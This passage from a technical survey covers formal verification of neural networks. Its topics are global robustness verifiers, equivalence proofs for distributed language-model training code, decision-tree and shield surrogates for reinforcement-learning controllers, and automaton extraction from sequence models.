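An equivalence check assumes that the two networks should agree, which isn't true when fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour. If engineers retrain the ACAS Xu network to satisfy property 8, it should disagree with the original on the faulty inputs. The check can't distinguish these intended corrections from new mistakes. The engineers could instead prove property 8 on the retrained network and equivalence everywhere else. This is possible because a few inequalities describe where property 8 applies. Image classifiers rarely come with such a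 description, so a change meant only for certain photographs is much harder to check this way.

Retraining also makes the proofs slower. Teuber and colleagues found that, on a set of small rice classifiers, tracking made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster in the median case when the total change in weights was small. Much of that speedup disappeared as the change grew.

### Two runs of one network

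Difference tracking can also compare a network with itself on two nearby inputs, which requires no trusted original. The usual robustness property concerns changes to one chosen input. *Global robustness* concerns every pair of nearby inputs in a region. One version limits how far an output can move:

if x and y are in X and differ by at most r in every input, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a verifier for this property. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a neuron is on or off, while SABRE splits on which of the two runs gives the neuron the larger input. Suppose a neuron's inputs in the two runs differ by at most 0.1. SABRE's initial bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.05 even when the inputs are equal. Once SABRE assumes that the first run has the larger input,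 the output difference must lie between 0 and the input difference, so equal inputs give equal outputs. The method is incomplete because the neuron may still be on or off within each case.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems about networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. An existing tool, RaVeN, solved 115 without splitting, and SABRE solved 204 more, leaving about 60% unsolved. On ACAS Xu, SABRE added 67 solutions, while two versions that split individual neurons added 12 and 9. On the CIFAR image classifier, those versions added 28 and 31, while SABRE added 23. SABRE did worst on CIFAR when the two inputs were very close together, because the differences it splits on were small.

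For the image networks, "global" is an overstatement, because both inputs had to lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of one chosen image in every pixel.

Unless a classifier gives every input the same class, it must classify some nearby inputs differently, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore again makes the requirement depend on confidence. In the stricter version, any input near a confidently classified one must receive the same class. The weaker version requires this only if the network is confident about both inputs.

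Their tool, TwoSafe, builds on VeryDiff, but the difference no longer starts at 0. For an input between 0 and 1 and a distance of at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

The shared unknown e₁ moves both inputs across the range together, while e₂ and e₃ let them differ by up to 0.1. TwoSafe splits the unknowns rather than the input range, because checking the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Splitting the unknowns leaves enough overlap to cover every pair. Athavale and colleagues checked the core of this argument with the proof assistant Isabelle.

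The previous tool for this property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved the stricter version for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, for inputs at most 0.001 apart on a normalised scale. This took 182 seconds at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and nearly two hours at 0.7, but TwoSafe timed out at 0.6. The proof covers every direction and heading of the intruder, but only narrow ranges of distance and speed.

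TwoSafe also proved the stricter version for a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, over its entire normalised input range. The network has 500 ReLUs, and the proof took 1.4 seconds with a confidence threshold of 0.6 and the same distance of 0.001. This network was probably easier to verify than most because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. When Athavale and colleagues raised the distance to 0.01, TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that the network put in different classes, each with more than 60% confidence.

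## Distributed language-model code checked against the single-device model

The largest language models don't fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers split each model across hundreds or thousands of chips. The code must specify which chip holds which numbers and when the chips exchange results. A mistake in this code can make the model train on wrong values or give worse answers, often without causing a crash.

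The specification is the model written as if for one enormous device, and the implementation is the distributed version of the same model. Researchers have proved the two equivalent for models with 405 billion and 671 billion parameters, roughly 3,000 and 5,000 times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition. Proofs at this scale are possible because they concern how the code arranges the calculation, which does not depend on what the model has learned.

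### A matrix product on two devices

A *computation graph* represents a model as a network of operations. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each edge carries a *tensor*, an array of numbers, from one operation to the next. Suppose one node multiplies a row X by a column W:

X = (1, 2, 3, 4) and W = (5, 6, 7, 8)

XW = 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70

To share the work, the first device takes the first half of each and computes 5 + 12 = 17. The second takes the other half and computes 21 + 32 = 53. Neither number is the answer, so the devices run an *all-reduce*, which adds their results and gives each device the sum, 70. The same rule works for matrices of any size, if X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of X, and W₁ and W₂ the top and bottom halves of W:

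XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂

If the code omits the all-reduce, the two devices continue with their partial sums, 17 and 53, instead of the total, 70. If it runs the all-reduce twice, both continue with 140. Checking tensor shapes won't catch either mistake, because each result is still a single number.

Real mistakes are often of this kind. *It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one at ByteDance, where engineers changed how the code divided the inputs but not how it divided the weights. The devices computed X₁W₁ and X₂W₂, but the full output also needed X₁W₂ and X₂W₁. The paper's tool, Entangle, tests whether rearranging and adding the distributed outputs is enough to rebuild the single-device output. Here it wasn't, because no device had computed X₁W₂ or X₂W₁.

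Comparing the two versions on sample inputs is not fully reliable, because rounding depends on the order of the operations. A conference talk on *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gave the example of a GPU that multiplied one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of the whole matrix. The results should have been identical but differed by up to 1,669. Differences like that can mask a real bug. In the training framework Megatron-LM, an error that scaled the training loss wrongly on multiple GPUs was more than eight months old when developers tracked it down.

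### Checking a training plan in stages

TrainVerify avoids rounding by doing algebra. It takes the single-device graph and the distributed graph for one full training step, including the backward pass that computes the gradients and the update to the weights. It then replaces every number with a symbol that stands for any real number. For the small product, the two graphs give:

single device: x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + x₄w₄

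two devices: (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂) + (x₃w₃ + x₄w₄)

The SMT solver Z3 then proves that the formulas are equal for all values of the symbols.

The tool also needs a record of which distributed tensors correspond to which original ones, called the *lineage*. For example, the lineage might specify that X is X₁ and X₂ side by side, or that Y is the sum of two partial results. The distributed graph is equivalent to the original if, for every input, every original tensor equals its distributed parts combined as the lineage specifies.

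A formula for all 126 layers of Llama 3 405B would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at tensors with a lineage. In each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs match. The proof holds only if every stage passes. CoVeNN uses the same assume-guarantee reasoning on ordinary networks, but it has to search for a useful condition to pass between the parts, while TrainVerify gets that condition from the lineage. According to Lu and colleagues, a wrong lineage can cause a false alarm but not a false proof.

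Like translation validation for compilers, the method checks each plan separately. It doesn't prove that nnScaler, the framework that generates the plans, is correct for every model.

### Why a smaller version is enough

A single stage can still contain millions of symbols. Multiplying a 256 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix involves about 1.6 million numbers, counting the result. *Shape reduction* keeps every operation in the graph but shrinks the tensors. The new sizes must fit together, and any dimension that an operation sums over must keep at least two entries so that there is still an addition to check. A solver finds the smallest sizes that meet these conditions.

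Lu and colleagues argue that a proof for the small tensors extends to the full-size ones, for two reasons.

First, the operations are repetitive. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, and the entry in row i and column j uses row i of the first matrix and column j of the second. The positions of the inputs to each entry are therefore a linear function of the entry's own position, plus a constant. If two such functions agree at positions 0 and 1 in every dimension, they agree everywhere, just as two straight lines that share two points are the same line.

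The second reason applies to sums. If two operations give the same result on any two numbers, and neither depends on the order or grouping of its inputs, they also give the same result on any longer list.

The argument only works for operations this regular. An operation that treated position 5,000 differently from the others could pass the small check and still be wrong at full size. Attention masks (which control the words a model can use), table lookups and picking the k largest values don't fit the pattern directly, and the researchers handle them separately.

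With both techniques, TrainVerify took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9.0 hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048 GPUs. It ran on one machine with a 32-core processor and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Making the original tensors larger barely affected the verification time, but adding layers or devices increased it.

The tool also caught all 14 real bugs that the researchers recreated in training plans, each in under a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler. In one, the code divided a text between devices but didn't divide the table of position codes to match, so each device treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

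The two large proofs cover plans that nnScaler generated, not the code that Meta and DeepSeek used, and the DeepSeek plan only approximates the official setup. nnScaler also produced the single-device graphs, so if it misread a model's code, both graphs could contain the same error. The proofs also assume that the communication libraries are correct, as well as the *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on a chip.

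### Rewriting one graph into the other

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a much faster tool that works mostly without a solver. It uses an *e-graph*, a data structure that groups equal expressions into classes.

Suppose one program computes 2(x + y) and another computes 2y + 2x. The two expressions start in separate classes. The rule a(b + c) = ab + ac adds 2x + 2y to the first class, and the rule a + b = b + a then adds 2y + 2x, so the two classes merge. This proves that the programs agree. Rules add expressions without deleting any, so applying one rule first can't block another. Applying all the rules until nothing new appears is called *equality saturation*.

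Scalify adds facts about how the devices share each tensor. In the two-device product, it starts from the fact that the code has split X by columns and W by rows. It then uses one rule to infer that each device holds a partial result, and another to infer that an all-reduce turns partial results into full copies. If the all-reduce is missing, the result stays partial and no rule applies to the next operation. Scalify reports the line of source code where this happens.

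It can also detect numbers in the wrong order. For example, reshaping a table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into three rows gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), while transposing it gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Both results have the right shape. One of the known bugs in Amazon's software was this kind of mix-up.

The rules don't depend on matrix size, and Scalify reuses its results when a layer has the same structure as an earlier one. This makes it very fast, even on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

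| Model | GPUs in TrainVerify's plan | TrainVerify | Scalify (32 processor cores in the plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | 512 | 0.2 hours | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 70B | 512 | 2.4 hours | 1 min 40 s |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 hours | 2 min 37 s |

Scalify detected 17 of the 19 known bugs that the researchers recreated. The other two arose outside the graph. It also found five new bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks.

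Zulkifli and colleagues object that TrainVerify can take days on very large models, that its shape reduction assumes linearity, that many frameworks don't keep the lineage it needs, and that a failed proof is hard to trace to a line of code.

The first objection is out of date. The June 2025 preprint by Lu and colleagues reported up to 47 hours, but the version published that October cut this to 9. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation can be nonlinear, as softmax is, as long as the pattern of positions is linear.

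The objection about lineage is more serious, because Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't apply directly to frameworks such as Megatron-LM, which have no graph-based plan. Scalify needs lineage information only for the inputs and derives the rest.

The times in the table aren't directly comparable, however. Scalify checked graphs for running a finished model, which have no backward pass, and it doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism, where different devices hold different layers. All three TrainVerify plans in the table included a backward pass, and the two larger ones also used pipeline parallelism. Scalify also relies on handwritten rules, and a wrong rule could lead to a false proof. TrainVerify has a similar weakness because its developers rewrote about 40 operations by hand in a form that Z3 can use.

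### Two implementations by different teams

A distributed graph is derived from the original, but the code that companies use to serve a model may be a separate program. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference versions of many models, while vLLM contains faster versions of the same models with different operations and memory layouts. Writing rules by hand for every difference would take too long.

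Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, describe Emerge, which works out the rules itself. It runs both programs on the same input and looks for places where the values nearly match. Each match is only a guess, so Emerge next looks for a general rule that would explain it. In GPT-2, one such rule is:

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides multiply a by c and add b, but the two libraries store the weights c in different layouts. Once Emerge accepts a rule, it merges the matching classes in an e-graph and can reuse the rule in later layers.

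Emerge uses Z3 to prove a rule when the operations in it have a simple exact definition. When a rule involves *opaque kernels*, whose inner workings the graph doesn't show, Emerge only tests it on random inputs. Of the 86 rules Emerge used on five complete models, Z3 proved 64, and the other 22 passed random tests. Those 22 included most of the attention rules. All five models use attention, so probably none of the five results is fully proved.

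The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters and took 350 seconds. Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs. It missed two of the other three because they are in code branches that its test inputs never triggered.

The tool found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. In one, when the user chose certain fast kernels, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls attention scaling. In another, vLLM left out a scaling step that the first Qwen models need for texts over a certain length, so the error appeared only on those inputs.

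### Nothing about what the model has learned

These tools can check such large models because they don't use the values of the weights. In the two-device product, w₁ is the same unknown number in both formulas. The formulas are equal whether w₁ is 5 or −300, and checking a layer with a billion weights takes no more reasoning than checking one with a few. Reluplex, by contrast, needs the actual parameters of an ACAS Xu network to verify it, because they determine whether a score stays below a limit.

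The proof for Llama 3 405B shows that the distributed code carries out the model's calculation correctly. It does not show whether that calculation produces true, safe or useful text, so it would hold just as well if the weights were random or if somebody had trained a model of the same design to give false answers.

TrainVerify's result covers learning in one limited sense. If the distributed and single-device versions start a training step with the same weights and data, they finish it with the same new weights. Repeating this for every step means that, in exact arithmetic, thousands of GPUs would produce the same model as one giant device, but the result doesn't show how that model would behave.

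A proof of equivalence could still be useful as part of a larger proof. If someone proved that the single-device model never produces a certain output, equivalence would extend that result to the distributed version, much as CompCert's proof extends requirements proved for source code to the compiled code. But proving the result for the single-device model would require the actual weights and face all the difficulties of verifying a large network.

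### Real numbers and the chip's numbers

Even the claim about the code holds only in exact arithmetic. As with the network verifiers, a proof over real numbers does not bound how much rounding can change the results on a chip.

Rounding could affect the text a model produces. A language model gives a score to each possible next word or word fragment, and the program often picks the highest. As with a surrogate, the choice is certain to stay the same only if the highest score exceeds the next by more than twice the largest possible change in any score, and none of these tools limits that change. If the top two scores are almost tied, rounding could change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards might then be different.

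A solver can represent every bit of a fixed-length whole number exactly, so rounding is not a problem for these numbers. Zhu and colleagues used this approach in EquivFusion to compare a PyTorch dot product with a circuit of logic gates. Each of the two vectors held two 8-bit integers, giving about 4.3 billion possible inputs. The solver proved the two versions equivalent for an 8-bit output.

When the researchers widened the output to 32 bits, the solver found a mismatch, which they traced to how the circuit extends the sign of intermediate values. The 8-bit pattern 11111111 stands for −1. Copying its first bit into the 24 new places keeps the value at −1, while filling them with zeros gives 255. The last eight bits are the same either way, so checking the 8-bit output can't reveal this kind of difference. The example is tiny, but its proof applies to the arithmetic the circuit performs.

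### Faults that these proofs don't cover

A training run can be wrong even when its distribution plan is correct. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system that Amazon uses to compare each part of a run with a trusted reference, such as the model's official files or a recalculation at higher precision. The system provides evidence from tests, not proofs. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning training continued with no error message and a falling loss.

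A tool like TrainVerify is designed to catch some of these mistakes. When eight GPUs shared each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights received eight times the correct gradient because the code ran an all-reduce on a gradient that the devices had already summed.

Many of the other errors were unrelated to distribution. Of the 61, 27 arose in preparing the training text, resuming from a saved state or converting model files. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the code left the token that ends a reply out of the training targets, so the model wasn't trained to stop. For gpt-oss-20b, a conversion step transposed one matrix in each of 32 parts of the model. The matrices were square, so transposing them didn't change their shapes. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training and the run passed its stability checks.

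Rounding alone caused one silent problem. In a run that stored its weights in a 16-bit format, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step did not. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in that format are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight increased by 0.000005 rounds back to its old value. The update is correct in exact arithmetic, so TrainVerify would not flag it.

Tests like these have to allow for harmless rounding errors, which can be almost as large as the errors some bugs cause. When Plumbline compares gradients with a reference, it accepts an error of up to four times the normal noise, so a bug with a smaller effect would pass. In the cases that Wen and colleagues examined, steps with no known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, while defective steps that failed the check started at 4.35 times.

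## Decision trees and short programs extracted from controllers

A *controller* repeatedly reads the state of a machine and chooses an action. People mainly want to know whether its learned behaviour is safe, which proofs about distributed code can't show because they hold whatever the model has learned. Many neural controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to higher reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of guarantees about such networks as a major barrier to using them.

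One approach is to extract a surrogate from the network and verify the surrogate instead. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the pole is leaning more than 2 degrees to the right, and ends at a leaf with an action.

### Training a tree to imitate a network

The obvious method is to record the network at work and train a tree on its states and actions. But the tree will sometimes make a mistake, and the mistake may lead to a state that the network never visited, where the tree has no example to follow. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore collects states that the tree itself visits:

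1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and train a first tree on them.
2. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached.
3. Add these records to the earlier ones, train a new tree on all of them, and return to step 2.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

An older method, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER also gives each state a weight, so that the tree learns most from states where a mistake would be costly:

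weight = reward the network would go on to collect − reward it would collect after first taking the worst action

An example in the paper is essentially a corridor with a door near the left end that leads to a reward of 30, and a reward of 29.5 at the right end. The network walks left and turns at the door. A copy that always walks left differs from the network in only one state, but it misses the door and gets nothing. A copy that always walks right gets 29.5, even though it differs from the network in almost every state. Plain fidelity therefore ranks the copy that gets nothing above the one that gets 29.5.

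The weights also make the trees smaller. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

### What the solver proved

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how Atari Pong evolves, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They could only check how far a given state can change before the tree picks a different action. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. With a neural controller for the same game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

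For a full proof, they wrote a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. Within each leaf the action is fixed, and the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so the game divides into regions with a linear rule for each:

if the state s is in region i, the next state is βᵢs

The solver Z3 can chain these rules over many steps. Bastani and colleagues used it to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length.

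Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers then proved that adding one question at the top of the tree fixes the problem, as does making the paddle slightly longer. Each check took under 5 seconds.

The original network did not have this fault, so the tree differed from it in a case that mattered despite matching its perfect score. The proof for the repaired tree also doesn't apply to the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples. In the surrogate argument, this means they had a bound on the surrogate g but no proved ε.

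For cart-pole, where a cart must move to keep the pole on top of it upright, a decision tree with one question and two leaves got a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

Ten steps is a very short period to check. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new trees with VIPER on the standard version of cart-pole, chose three with nearly perfect scores, and checked them with a verifier that moves boxes of states forward one step at a time. All three passed the 10-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. In one tree, only 12 of 100 million random starting states led to a failure, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have found none.

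### Using the tree as the controller

If engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, the proof applies to the deployed system, but performance may drop. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

An extracted tree can match its network on recorded states but behave differently when it controls the system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a cart-pole tree closely matched its network on recorded states. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept switching the direction of the force, while the network applied force smoothly. On a real machine, that switching could wear out the motor.

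If only the tree will run, engineers may not need to train a network first. In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina search for trees directly. König and colleagues start from trees trained by reinforcement learning, and use the verifier's counterexamples to choose starting states for more training. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably gets out within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 for the same training without counterexamples.

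### Letting a verified program overrule the network

Engineers can also keep the network and let a simpler, verified program step in when necessary. This arrangement is called a *shield*. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extract the program from the network and prove it safe for an unlimited time using an *inductive invariant*. This is a set of states that meets three conditions:

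- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the program's action leads to another state in the set.

Suppose a controller adds a number a to a position x at each step. The position starts between −3 and 3 and is unsafe beyond 10 in either direction. The program sets a = −x/2, which halves x, so the range from −4 to 4 is an inductive invariant. If x is 3 and the network outputs a = 2, the next position would be 5, outside the invariant, so the shield uses the program's action and x becomes 1.5. If the network outputs a = 0.5 instead, the shield allows it.

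The network can therefore do anything that keeps the system inside the invariant, and the network and shield together are safe even if the network alone is not. The shield may interrupt the network unnecessarily. In the example, position 5 is not unsafe, and the program could have recovered from it. A larger invariant would have allowed the move.

In practice, the programs are short. For a pendulum that must stay upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, Zhu and colleagues extracted this one:

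action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A solver looks for an invariant written as a polynomial inequality. If the solver can't prove one formula safe from every starting state, the tool finds another formula for the remaining states and joins the formulas with an "if". With a stricter limit on the pendulum's swing, the program needed three formulas.

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 control tasks, with 5 million decisions per task. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

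| Task | Numbers in the state | Failures without shield, in 1,000 runs | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
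| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented every failure. Even on the oscillator, they overruled fewer than 2% of the network's decisions, and 74% of those interventions were necessary. The main argument for keeping the network is that the program alone was slower than the shielded network on all 15 tasks, by 36% in the median case and by a factor of 3.5 for the self-driving car.

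On the self-driving task, making the invariant more detailed by raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4% but increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%.

A shield also needs an accurate model of the machine, because it checks an action by predicting the next state. Zhu and colleagues allow for limited disturbances, such as a curving road, but a larger error in the model could invalidate the guarantee. Their proofs treat time as a series of hundredth-of-a-second steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

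### Proving that the tree and the network agree

A proof about the tree would carry over to the network if the two always chose the same action. Each leaf of a VIPER tree covers a box of states, so a network verifier could check for each leaf that the network chooses the leaf's action everywhere in the box. These checks have the same form as the ACAS Xu properties.

The methods for this exist, but no published work seems to apply them to an extracted tree's own leaves. One reason may be that exact agreement is rarely possible. Suppose a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 pushes left when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and right otherwise. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase. If its leaves form a 10 × 10 grid, the boundary cuts through 10 of the 100 boxes, and the check fails in each of those 10. A 100 × 100 grid reduces the failing share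 from 10% to 1% but has 10,000 boxes to check. With more inputs, the number of boxes grows much faster.

Damour and colleagues had the same difficulty with the ACAS Xu networks, and they used the table wherever the proof failed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two simplified collision-avoidance systems. The networks reproduce at least 97% of the table's entries, and a small table stores the rest. However, they compare the network with the table only at the table's points, so the result guarantees less than a proof about whole boxes. An extracted tree could serve as the fallback in the same way if it had been verified.

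Another option is to check individual rules instead of a whole tree. The tool *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules from a network's neuron activations and can pass them to Marabou for proof. No generally fast method for checking such rules is known. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that most versions of the problem are coNP-complete, as is checking whether two networks are equivalent.

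It is also possible to build a tree that is equal to the network from the start. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, do this by asking about weighted sums of the inputs, which can follow a diagonal boundary. Their smallest example has a single hidden neuron and scores three actions:

0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁)

The tree first tests whether x₁ is above 0, which determines whether the neuron is on. If x₁ is not above 0, the tree chooses the first action. Otherwise, it tests whether x₁ is above 0.001, and chooses the third action if so and the first if not. The tree has three leaves and chooses the same action as the network on every input, so any proof about one holds for the other.

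Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers into a decision tree in under a minute, including one with two layers of 32 neurons. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on a car-and-hill task, but at most twice as fast on cart-pole. By their upper bound on tree size, doubling the width of a network with two hidden layers can multiply the number of nodes by 16 if the network has two inputs, and by 256 if it has four.

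*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) calls complete conversion intractable for practical use. Its algorithm, RENTT, builds only the branches that recorded inputs follow. The tree matches the network exactly on those branches, but a new input may require a branch that RENTT didn't build.

### Trusting the tree as a description

Some researchers verify the tree, run the network, and use simulation to argue that the result carries over to the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for teams of five to seven simulated drones. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out decisions. Model checking showed that 16 of 18 properties held and gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. In simulations of the original networks, the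 safety figures differed from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence about typical missions but not a proof about the networks. At 97.9% agreement, a tree would differ from its network about four times in a 200-step mission. The model checker also relied on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal estimate a collision probability of 0.41% and calculate that errors in the estimates of neighbours' behaviour could add as much as 1.68 percentage points. The total could therefore reach about 2.1%, which is over the limit, although they conclude that it would stay well below 1%.

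People also use trees just to explain what a network does. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes explanations of an agent's behaviour from a tree trained with DAgger. If the tree mispredicts the agent's action in some state, the explanation may be wrong too, even if it describes the tree accurately. A tree that replaces the network doesn't have this problem because it determines the behaviour.

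### Programs written by search and by language models

A *programmatic policy* is a controller written as a short program. Recent methods often produce such a program without copying a neural network. *DiPRL* (2026) finds strong policies in a language with only if-else statements. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write programs that play games.

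Language models can also write the program directly, but they are not well suited to guessing its constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to write the program's structure and a numerical search to tune the constants. As with LLVM proofs written by language models, nobody has to trust the model if a verifier can check the program.

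*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example of what such programs look like. It concerns a workshop that must decide which job to do next, and one of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. The signs show that the rule applies when many operations are available and their durations are similar. A person can follow the rule, but less easily than one would expect from the word "readable".

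### Do simple programs exist for hard tasks?

The tree sizes support the common objection that small surrogates exist only for simple tasks. Cart-pole needed 3 nodes, Pong 769 and half-cheetah 9,757. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that nobody could work through a deep tree by hand. The drone trees had about 1,800 questions each and used 32 to 38 of the 50 quantities that Farooq and Iqbal had designed for the task. Without these quantities, agreement with the networks fell to 78.2%.

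A solver can check a tree even if people can't read it. Bastani and colleagues checked the robustness of the 769-node tree in seconds. Proving long-term safety is harder, even for small trees. On cart-pole, whose state has only four numbers, König and colleagues' verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

The objection applies less to shields, because a shield's program has to be safe but doesn't have to be good at the task. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a linear program could make a robot stand up but not learn to make it walk efficiently. Such a program might still keep a walking robot from falling. Their oscillator has 18 numbers in its state, and a single linear formula was enough to keep it safe.

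All of these methods need the state to be a fairly short list of numbers, and proofs of long-term safety also need equations for how those numbers change. The Pong network took the screen's pixels as input, while its tree took seven numbers, such as the ball's position, that other software had extracted from the image. The robustness results for the tree therefore assume that this software extracts the numbers correctly.

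## Automata and programs extracted from sequence models

The controllers in the previous section take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, while a *sequence model* takes a string of symbols, such as letters or words, of any length. There are infinitely many such strings, and two sequence models are equivalent only if they give the same output for every one.

The usual surrogate for such a model is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. It moves from state to state as it reads each symbol, and it accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each a switches between them, and each b leaves the state unchanged.

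A program can check whether two automata agree on every string, even though there are infinitely many strings. It runs the two in lockstep and records every pair of states they reach. Automata with 10 and 20 states have at most 200 pairs, so the search must end. If no recorded pair has one automaton accepting and the other rejecting, they agree on every string. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that this check takes polynomial time. If a neural network replaces one of the automata, the search may never end, because the network's internal state is a list of real numbers that may never repeat.

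### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, introduced L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a "teacher":

- A *membership query* asks whether the automaton should accept a particular string.
- An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton is right about every string. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample.

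L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell records the teacher's answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have identical rows, L* assumes they lead to the same state.

For strings with an even number of a's, L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string has zero a's, so the answer is "accept". L* then adds one letter at a time. The answer for "a" is "reject", which matches no existing row, so "a" becomes a second state. L* extends that prefix too:

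| Prefix | Answer with the empty suffix | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | even |
| a | reject | odd |
| b | accept | even |
| aa | accept | even |
| ab | reject | odd |

Every extension now matches one of the two states, so the table describes a complete automaton. L* proposes it, and the teacher confirms it after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

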